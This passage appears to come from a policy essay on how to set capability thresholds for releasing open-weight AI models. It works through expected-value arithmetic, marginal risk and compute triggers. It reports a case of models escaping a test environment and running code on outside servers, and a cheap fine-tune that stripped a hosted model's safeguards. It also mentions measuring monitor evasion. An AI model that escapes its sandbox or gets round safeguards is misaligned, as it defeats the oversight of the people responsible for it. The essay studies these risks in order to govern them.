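The example makes hosted models look safer than they are, because it assumes that the harm stops when the provider ends access. That assumption is roughly true of a model that helps people write fraudulent emails, but false for one that helps someone start a pandemic. If harm from the first period continued at the same rate through the second, the limit for a hosted model would be B/2H, or 3.3 percent, about the same as for open weights.

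It also assumes that nobody steals the weights and that an unreleased model does no harm. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, recounts an exception to the second assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during a security evaluation and run code on Hugging Face's servers. The example understates the harm from open weights too, because it gives both kinds of release the same H even though users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

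### If only use reveals the danger

The most doubtful assumption may be that researchers will learn the truth anyway. In the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had released a model with the abilities in question.

If nobody would learn anything by waiting, waiting has no option value. Publishing the weights is then better than holding them back whenever B − pH is positive, so the limit rises from 3.4 to 6.7 percent.

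Hosting becomes even more attractive, because it is now the only safe way to learn whether the model is harmful. It is worth B − pH in the first period and (1 − p)B in the second, while never releasing the model is worth zero. The total is positive if p is below 2B/(H + B), or 12.5 percent. A developer could therefore reasonably host a model that it expects to do more harm than good at first, because it can stop if the model proves harmful.

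A small trial is better still. If a tenth of the users get access in the first period, the benefit and the harm in that period fall to a tenth, and the trial is worthwhile up to a 44 percent chance of danger. This figure assumes that a tenth of the users will find the problem as reliably as all of them would. That is plausible for a common fault but less so for a rare kind of misuse, especially if the developer chose the users because it trusts them.

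### If similar weights are already public

Suppose people can already download a model that does most of the same damage, so the new one adds harm of only 15 per period instead of 150. The limit for publishing its weights becomes 10/(30 − 10), or 50 percent. A government would be wrong to restrict this model at a 5 percent chance of danger.

The 50 percent figure depends on the benefit staying at 10. If the new model is nearly a copy of the public one, most of its benefit is already available too. With an added benefit of 1 and an added harm of 15, the limit is 1/29, or 3.4 percent again. So the argument from similar public models works best when the new model is clearly more useful than those models but hardly more dangerous, such as a much better translator that is no better at hacking.

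### The usable range

These limits are probabilities, but a threshold has to be a test score. Goodman and colleagues set export limits on computers between two bounds, and a capability threshold can be set the same way. The lower bound is the availability floor, and the upper bound is the level at which a model becomes dangerous, minus a margin for error.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 140 on a test of some dangerous skill, and evaluators think a model becomes dangerous at 152. They might subtract 2 points from 152 because the test is imprecise, 2 because users will improve the model after release, and 1 for the progress developers make while officials write the rule. The threshold should then lie between 140 and 147. If the best open-weight score rises by one point a month, it will reach 147 in seven months, leaving no usable range.

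These numbers are invented, but real ones are similar. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of general ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If open-weight models improved at that rate, the range in the example would close in six months. At the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models without reasoning, it would close in 14 months.

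The margin for measurement error may have to be larger than 2 points. Epoch's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and that score combines many tests. A single dangerous skill is harder to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 10 percent succeed without the model and 30 percent with it. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 35, so the model could pose a minor problem or a very serious one.

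Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills AI systems need to speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

In the example, a government that misses the seven-month deadline can still accept a smaller margin until month 12. After that, anyone can download a model at the dangerous level, so restricting similar models would achieve little, and the government would do better to focus on defences and on the next dangerous ability.

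The seven months also depend on which developers are raising the floor. If every developer had to obey the threshold, nobody could publish a model that scored above 147, and the floor would stop there. The range closes only because the government cannot make some developers comply. This is a serious limitation for the United States, since most leading open-weight developers are Chinese. An agreement between the two countries on a single threshold could therefore achieve far more than either could by choosing a better number.

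### Objections to an early, low threshold

The calculations so far support setting the threshold for open weights early and fairly low. Critics raise several objections, some of which change those calculations.

Even temporary restrictions deprive people of some benefits of open release. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, though they found few studies of open-weight AI. A hosted model can't fully replace open weights, which let a hospital run a model without sending patient records to another company and let researchers examine the model directly.

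If the example includes such advantages, publishing weights is better than hosting the model at a 2 percent chance of danger when openness raises the benefit by at least 14 percent, from 10 to 11.4 per period. At a 5 percent chance, openness has to raise the benefit by 35 percent. A 14 percent increase seems easy to achieve for many models. Publishing is therefore the better choice when danger is unlikely, and a threshold should not restrict most models.

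Stout also objects that a ban on open-weight models would give a few American companies a legally protected market. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a paper by a Brazilian government adviser, makes a related point about countries, citing a 2024 finding that only 39 host public cloud regions and only 30 of those have the specialised chips that AI needs. Countries without these chips can either download a model or depend on foreign servers, and the shutdown of Fable 5 suggests that the risk of such dependence is real.

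The best argument against a low threshold seems to be that restricting releases can also close off options. The harm would build up slowly and be difficult to reverse, because companies that benefit from a restriction will lobby to keep it and customers who have built their systems around a hosted model can't easily leave. This objection has much less force against a threshold that covers only the few most dangerous models and lifts automatically when it no longer helps.

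Defenders of computer systems also need AI. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that free models running locally may be the only affordable way to check that many devices for fraudulent emails or intrusions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge partly for this reason.

If widespread defensive use raised the benefit in the example from 10 to 30, the limit for publishing weights would rise from 3.4 to 11 percent. But this depends on which skill the threshold covers. A model that checks emails doesn't need world-class hacking skill, so a threshold on advanced hacking could leave most defensive uses unrestricted.

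A low threshold will also catch many harmless models. Suppose that 4 out of 100 new open-weight models are dangerous, and a test flags 3 of them but also 12 of the 96 safe ones. Four fifths of the flagged models are then safe. The developer of a flagged model must wait one period, until researchers know whether the model is dangerous.

| Policy for the 100 models | Total value if H = 150 | Total value if added harm is 15 |
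|---|---|---|
| Publish all of them now | 800 | 1,880 |
| Make all of them wait | 960 | 960 |
| Make only the flagged ones wait | 1,520 | 1,790 |

Even this poor test is well worth using if the models could do great harm, because a false alarm means a loss of only 10, while each dangerous model caught avoids a loss of 280. When similar weights are already public, the same test does slightly more harm than good. A high rate of false alarms is therefore not enough reason to reject a threshold, but it becomes a serious problem if the delay has no deadline or if the floor has already passed the level the test is meant to detect.

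Stout's last objection is that controls on the spread of a technology only buy time. He cites a study of a 2007 US export rule that at first reduced China's imports of the targeted products but also led the affected Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents. Controls on AI would probably only buy time too. But in the example all the value of waiting comes from a single period of delay, so buying time is a reasonable goal if somebody uses it to test the model or repair software.

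### The marginal-risk approach

In July 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the US government not to restrict open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, prepare to respond quickly, and keep the option of restricting certain models later.

NTIA based this advice on marginal risk. Under its definition, a risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that people can already download. Companies and civil society groups that commented on the study mostly supported this approach. The approach prevents a government from restricting a model for giving out information that is in any library.

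The added risk of open weights over closed models can be hard to judge. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to cut off hackers linked to foreign governments who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* cited the same case as evidence that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available, and concluded that the marginal risk of open weights for military and intelligence research was unknown.

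NTIA advises keeping the option to restrict models later, but allowing a release permanently gives up part of that option. Although the government can still legally restrict the next model, it can't regain control over the level of capability already released. If models improve in small steps, each release gives up only a little control, and the government can lose the option entirely without ever deciding to.

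Suppose a rule allows any open-weight model that scores no more than 2 points above the floor. The floor starts at 140, and the dangerous level is 152. Developers release models that score 142, 144, 146, 148, 150 and 152, in that order. All six pass because each release raises the floor for the next, and the sixth is dangerous. The same rule would have rejected a jump straight from 140 to 152. A fixed threshold of 147 would have stopped the fourth model.

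*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that AI companies don't consistently say what they compare a new model with. Some compare it with the world before modern AI, and others with the most dangerous model already available.

Comparing a model with its rivals can also lower standards quickly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, points out that if one company drops its safeguards, many others could drop theirs at the same time, each believing that it adds no risk because the danger already exists. But some harms grow with the number of users. A popular chatbot that gives bad medical advice does additional damage even if a less popular one already gives the same advice.

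Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that once a model that scores 146 is public, blocking one that scores 148 prevents only the harm from the last 2 points, however alarming the total risk has become. The earlier releases may have been a mistake, but a government can't correct them by being strict with the next developer. And if another company will publish a similar model next month, blocking this one delays that added harm by only a month.

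This is right about the effect of blocking one model, but it is a poor basis for a rule, because a rule applies to the whole series. A government that decides in advance to stop at 147 can prevent the fourth, fifth and sixth releases, at least by the companies it controls. NTIA accepted part of this argument, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

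Part of the problem is bad accounting. If ten releases each add harm of 15 and a real benefit of 10, they add harm of 150 and a benefit of 100 in total, so the limit for the whole series is 50 percent, as it is for each step. Small steps are misleading when developers compare only the *added* harm of a new model with its *full* benefit. They are also misleading when harm rises suddenly at some level of capability, as it might when a model can first guide a novice through every stage of making a weapon.

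A sensible rule would therefore use both baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the situation on a stated date, helps determine whether the total risk has become too high and where to set the threshold. The current floor helps determine whether restricting a particular model would still make a difference.

### Comparing threshold designs

Tse and colleagues suggest that open-weight models may need a lower threshold than hosted ones, which makes sense unless the harm from a hosted model would also be permanent. In the example, evaluators might need a margin of 2 points for hosted models and 5 for open-weight ones, which would put the thresholds at 150 and 147 respectively. A developer could then sell access to a model that scored 148 as a hosted service without extra controls, but could not publish its weights. This would keep most of the benefit of release while still allowing the model to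 be restricted later.

*Staged release* means widening access gradually, so that problems can appear at one stage before the next begins. In the example, a developer could host the model in the first period and publish the weights in the second if the model proved safe. With a 2 percent chance of danger, immediate publication would then be better only if openness raised the benefit by more than 27 percent, compared with 14 percent without the promise of later publication. Staged release is attractive because it only postpones the advantages of openness. It still needs a fixed timetable, since a developer that profits from hosting the model may keep finding reasons to delay.

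NTIA says useful research during a staged release can take weeks, months or even years. Open-weight models are usually only months behind, so somebody else would often publish a similar model before a stage lasting years had ended.

Scheduled reviews deal with the rising floor. In the example, the floor would close the entire 12-point gap between annual reviews, but would rise only 3 points between quarterly ones. It would also help if each restriction expired unless officials presented evidence for renewing it, because the companies that benefit from a restriction are unlikely to ask for its removal.

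A threshold can also move automatically with the best open model. The abandoned US rule on model weights did this using training compute. The table compares a fixed threshold, one always 2 points above the floor, and one set at 147 or the floor, whichever is higher.

| Month | Availability floor | Fixed threshold | Floor plus 2 | Higher of 147 and the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 147 | 142 | 147 |
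| 6 | 146 | 147 | 148 | 147 |
| 9 | 149 | 147 | 151 | 149 |
| 12 | 152 | 147 | 154 | 152 |

By month 9 the fixed threshold restricts models weaker than one anybody can download. The threshold at floor plus 2 has the opposite fault. At the start it restricts a model that scores 143, well below the dangerous level, and by month 9 it allows one that scores 151. Developers can also raise this threshold themselves by publishing.

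The version in the last column avoids most of this. Developers may publish freely up to 147, and after that they may match the floor but not raise it. The threshold loosens only when somebody outside the government's reach has already published something better. A developer could try to cheat by having a foreign partner publish first, so the law would have to treat such a release as the developer's own. Officials would also need to measure the floor separately for each dangerous skill.

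All of these designs give developers some reason to publish before the rule begins, which a cut-off date in the past would reduce.

Someone also has to apply the threshold. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised one developer's safety test for an open-weight release as "a moving target" without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements for classifying models. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have more authority but are slow. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that publishes its criteria and certifies each model.

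They would also place a model in a stricter category provisionally if its developer hasn't shown that its safeguards survive further training. For open weights, the developer should bear this burden of proof, because a developer who is wrongly held back can return a month later with better evidence, but a government can't reverse a release it wrongly allowed.

### Capability tests and compute triggers

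Compute thresholds became harder to defend in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

California's law on frontier models covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of that year's Claude models fell below that threshold. Anthropic can still have duties under the law because of a larger model. But a government that relied on the threshold alone to identify dangerous models would have missed most of that year's releases from a leading developer.

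In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for plans for international agreements that depend on monitoring large data centres, since a smaller, unmonitored one might be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure says only "most", so the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He also argued that the important number is how much compute a dangerous ability requires.

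A threshold for irreversible releases has to cover open-weight models that reproduce a dangerous ability with little compute, which a compute trigger tends to miss.

A clear advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas officials can only test a model's abilities once it exists. This matters less than it seems for open weights, because the model can still be tested after training and before publication.

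Another possible measure is *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could better understand and monitor its AI systems.

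Loss has a weakness similar to that of compute, because it leaves out what a model learns later through *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward it for good results. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Anthropic tested these models under varying conditions, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is as large as the gap in the example above.

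Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic wants to combine tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new AI systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but companies and officials would have more to argue about.

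Training compute still works as an easy first filter. Toh and Jain recommend that it set "a floor, not a ceiling", so a large training run can put a model in a stricter category, but a small one isn't proof that the model is safe. A government could require a basic test of every model trained with more than a fairly low amount of compute, perhaps 10^24 operations, and restrict only those that fail. This threshold would cover many harmless models, but their developers would lose only the time and money spent on the test.

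Even a low trigger would miss the cheapest dangerous changes to a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a hosted OpenAI model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. No regulator can test every modified copy of a published model, so before release, evaluators should produce the most dangerous version they can and compare its score with the threshold.
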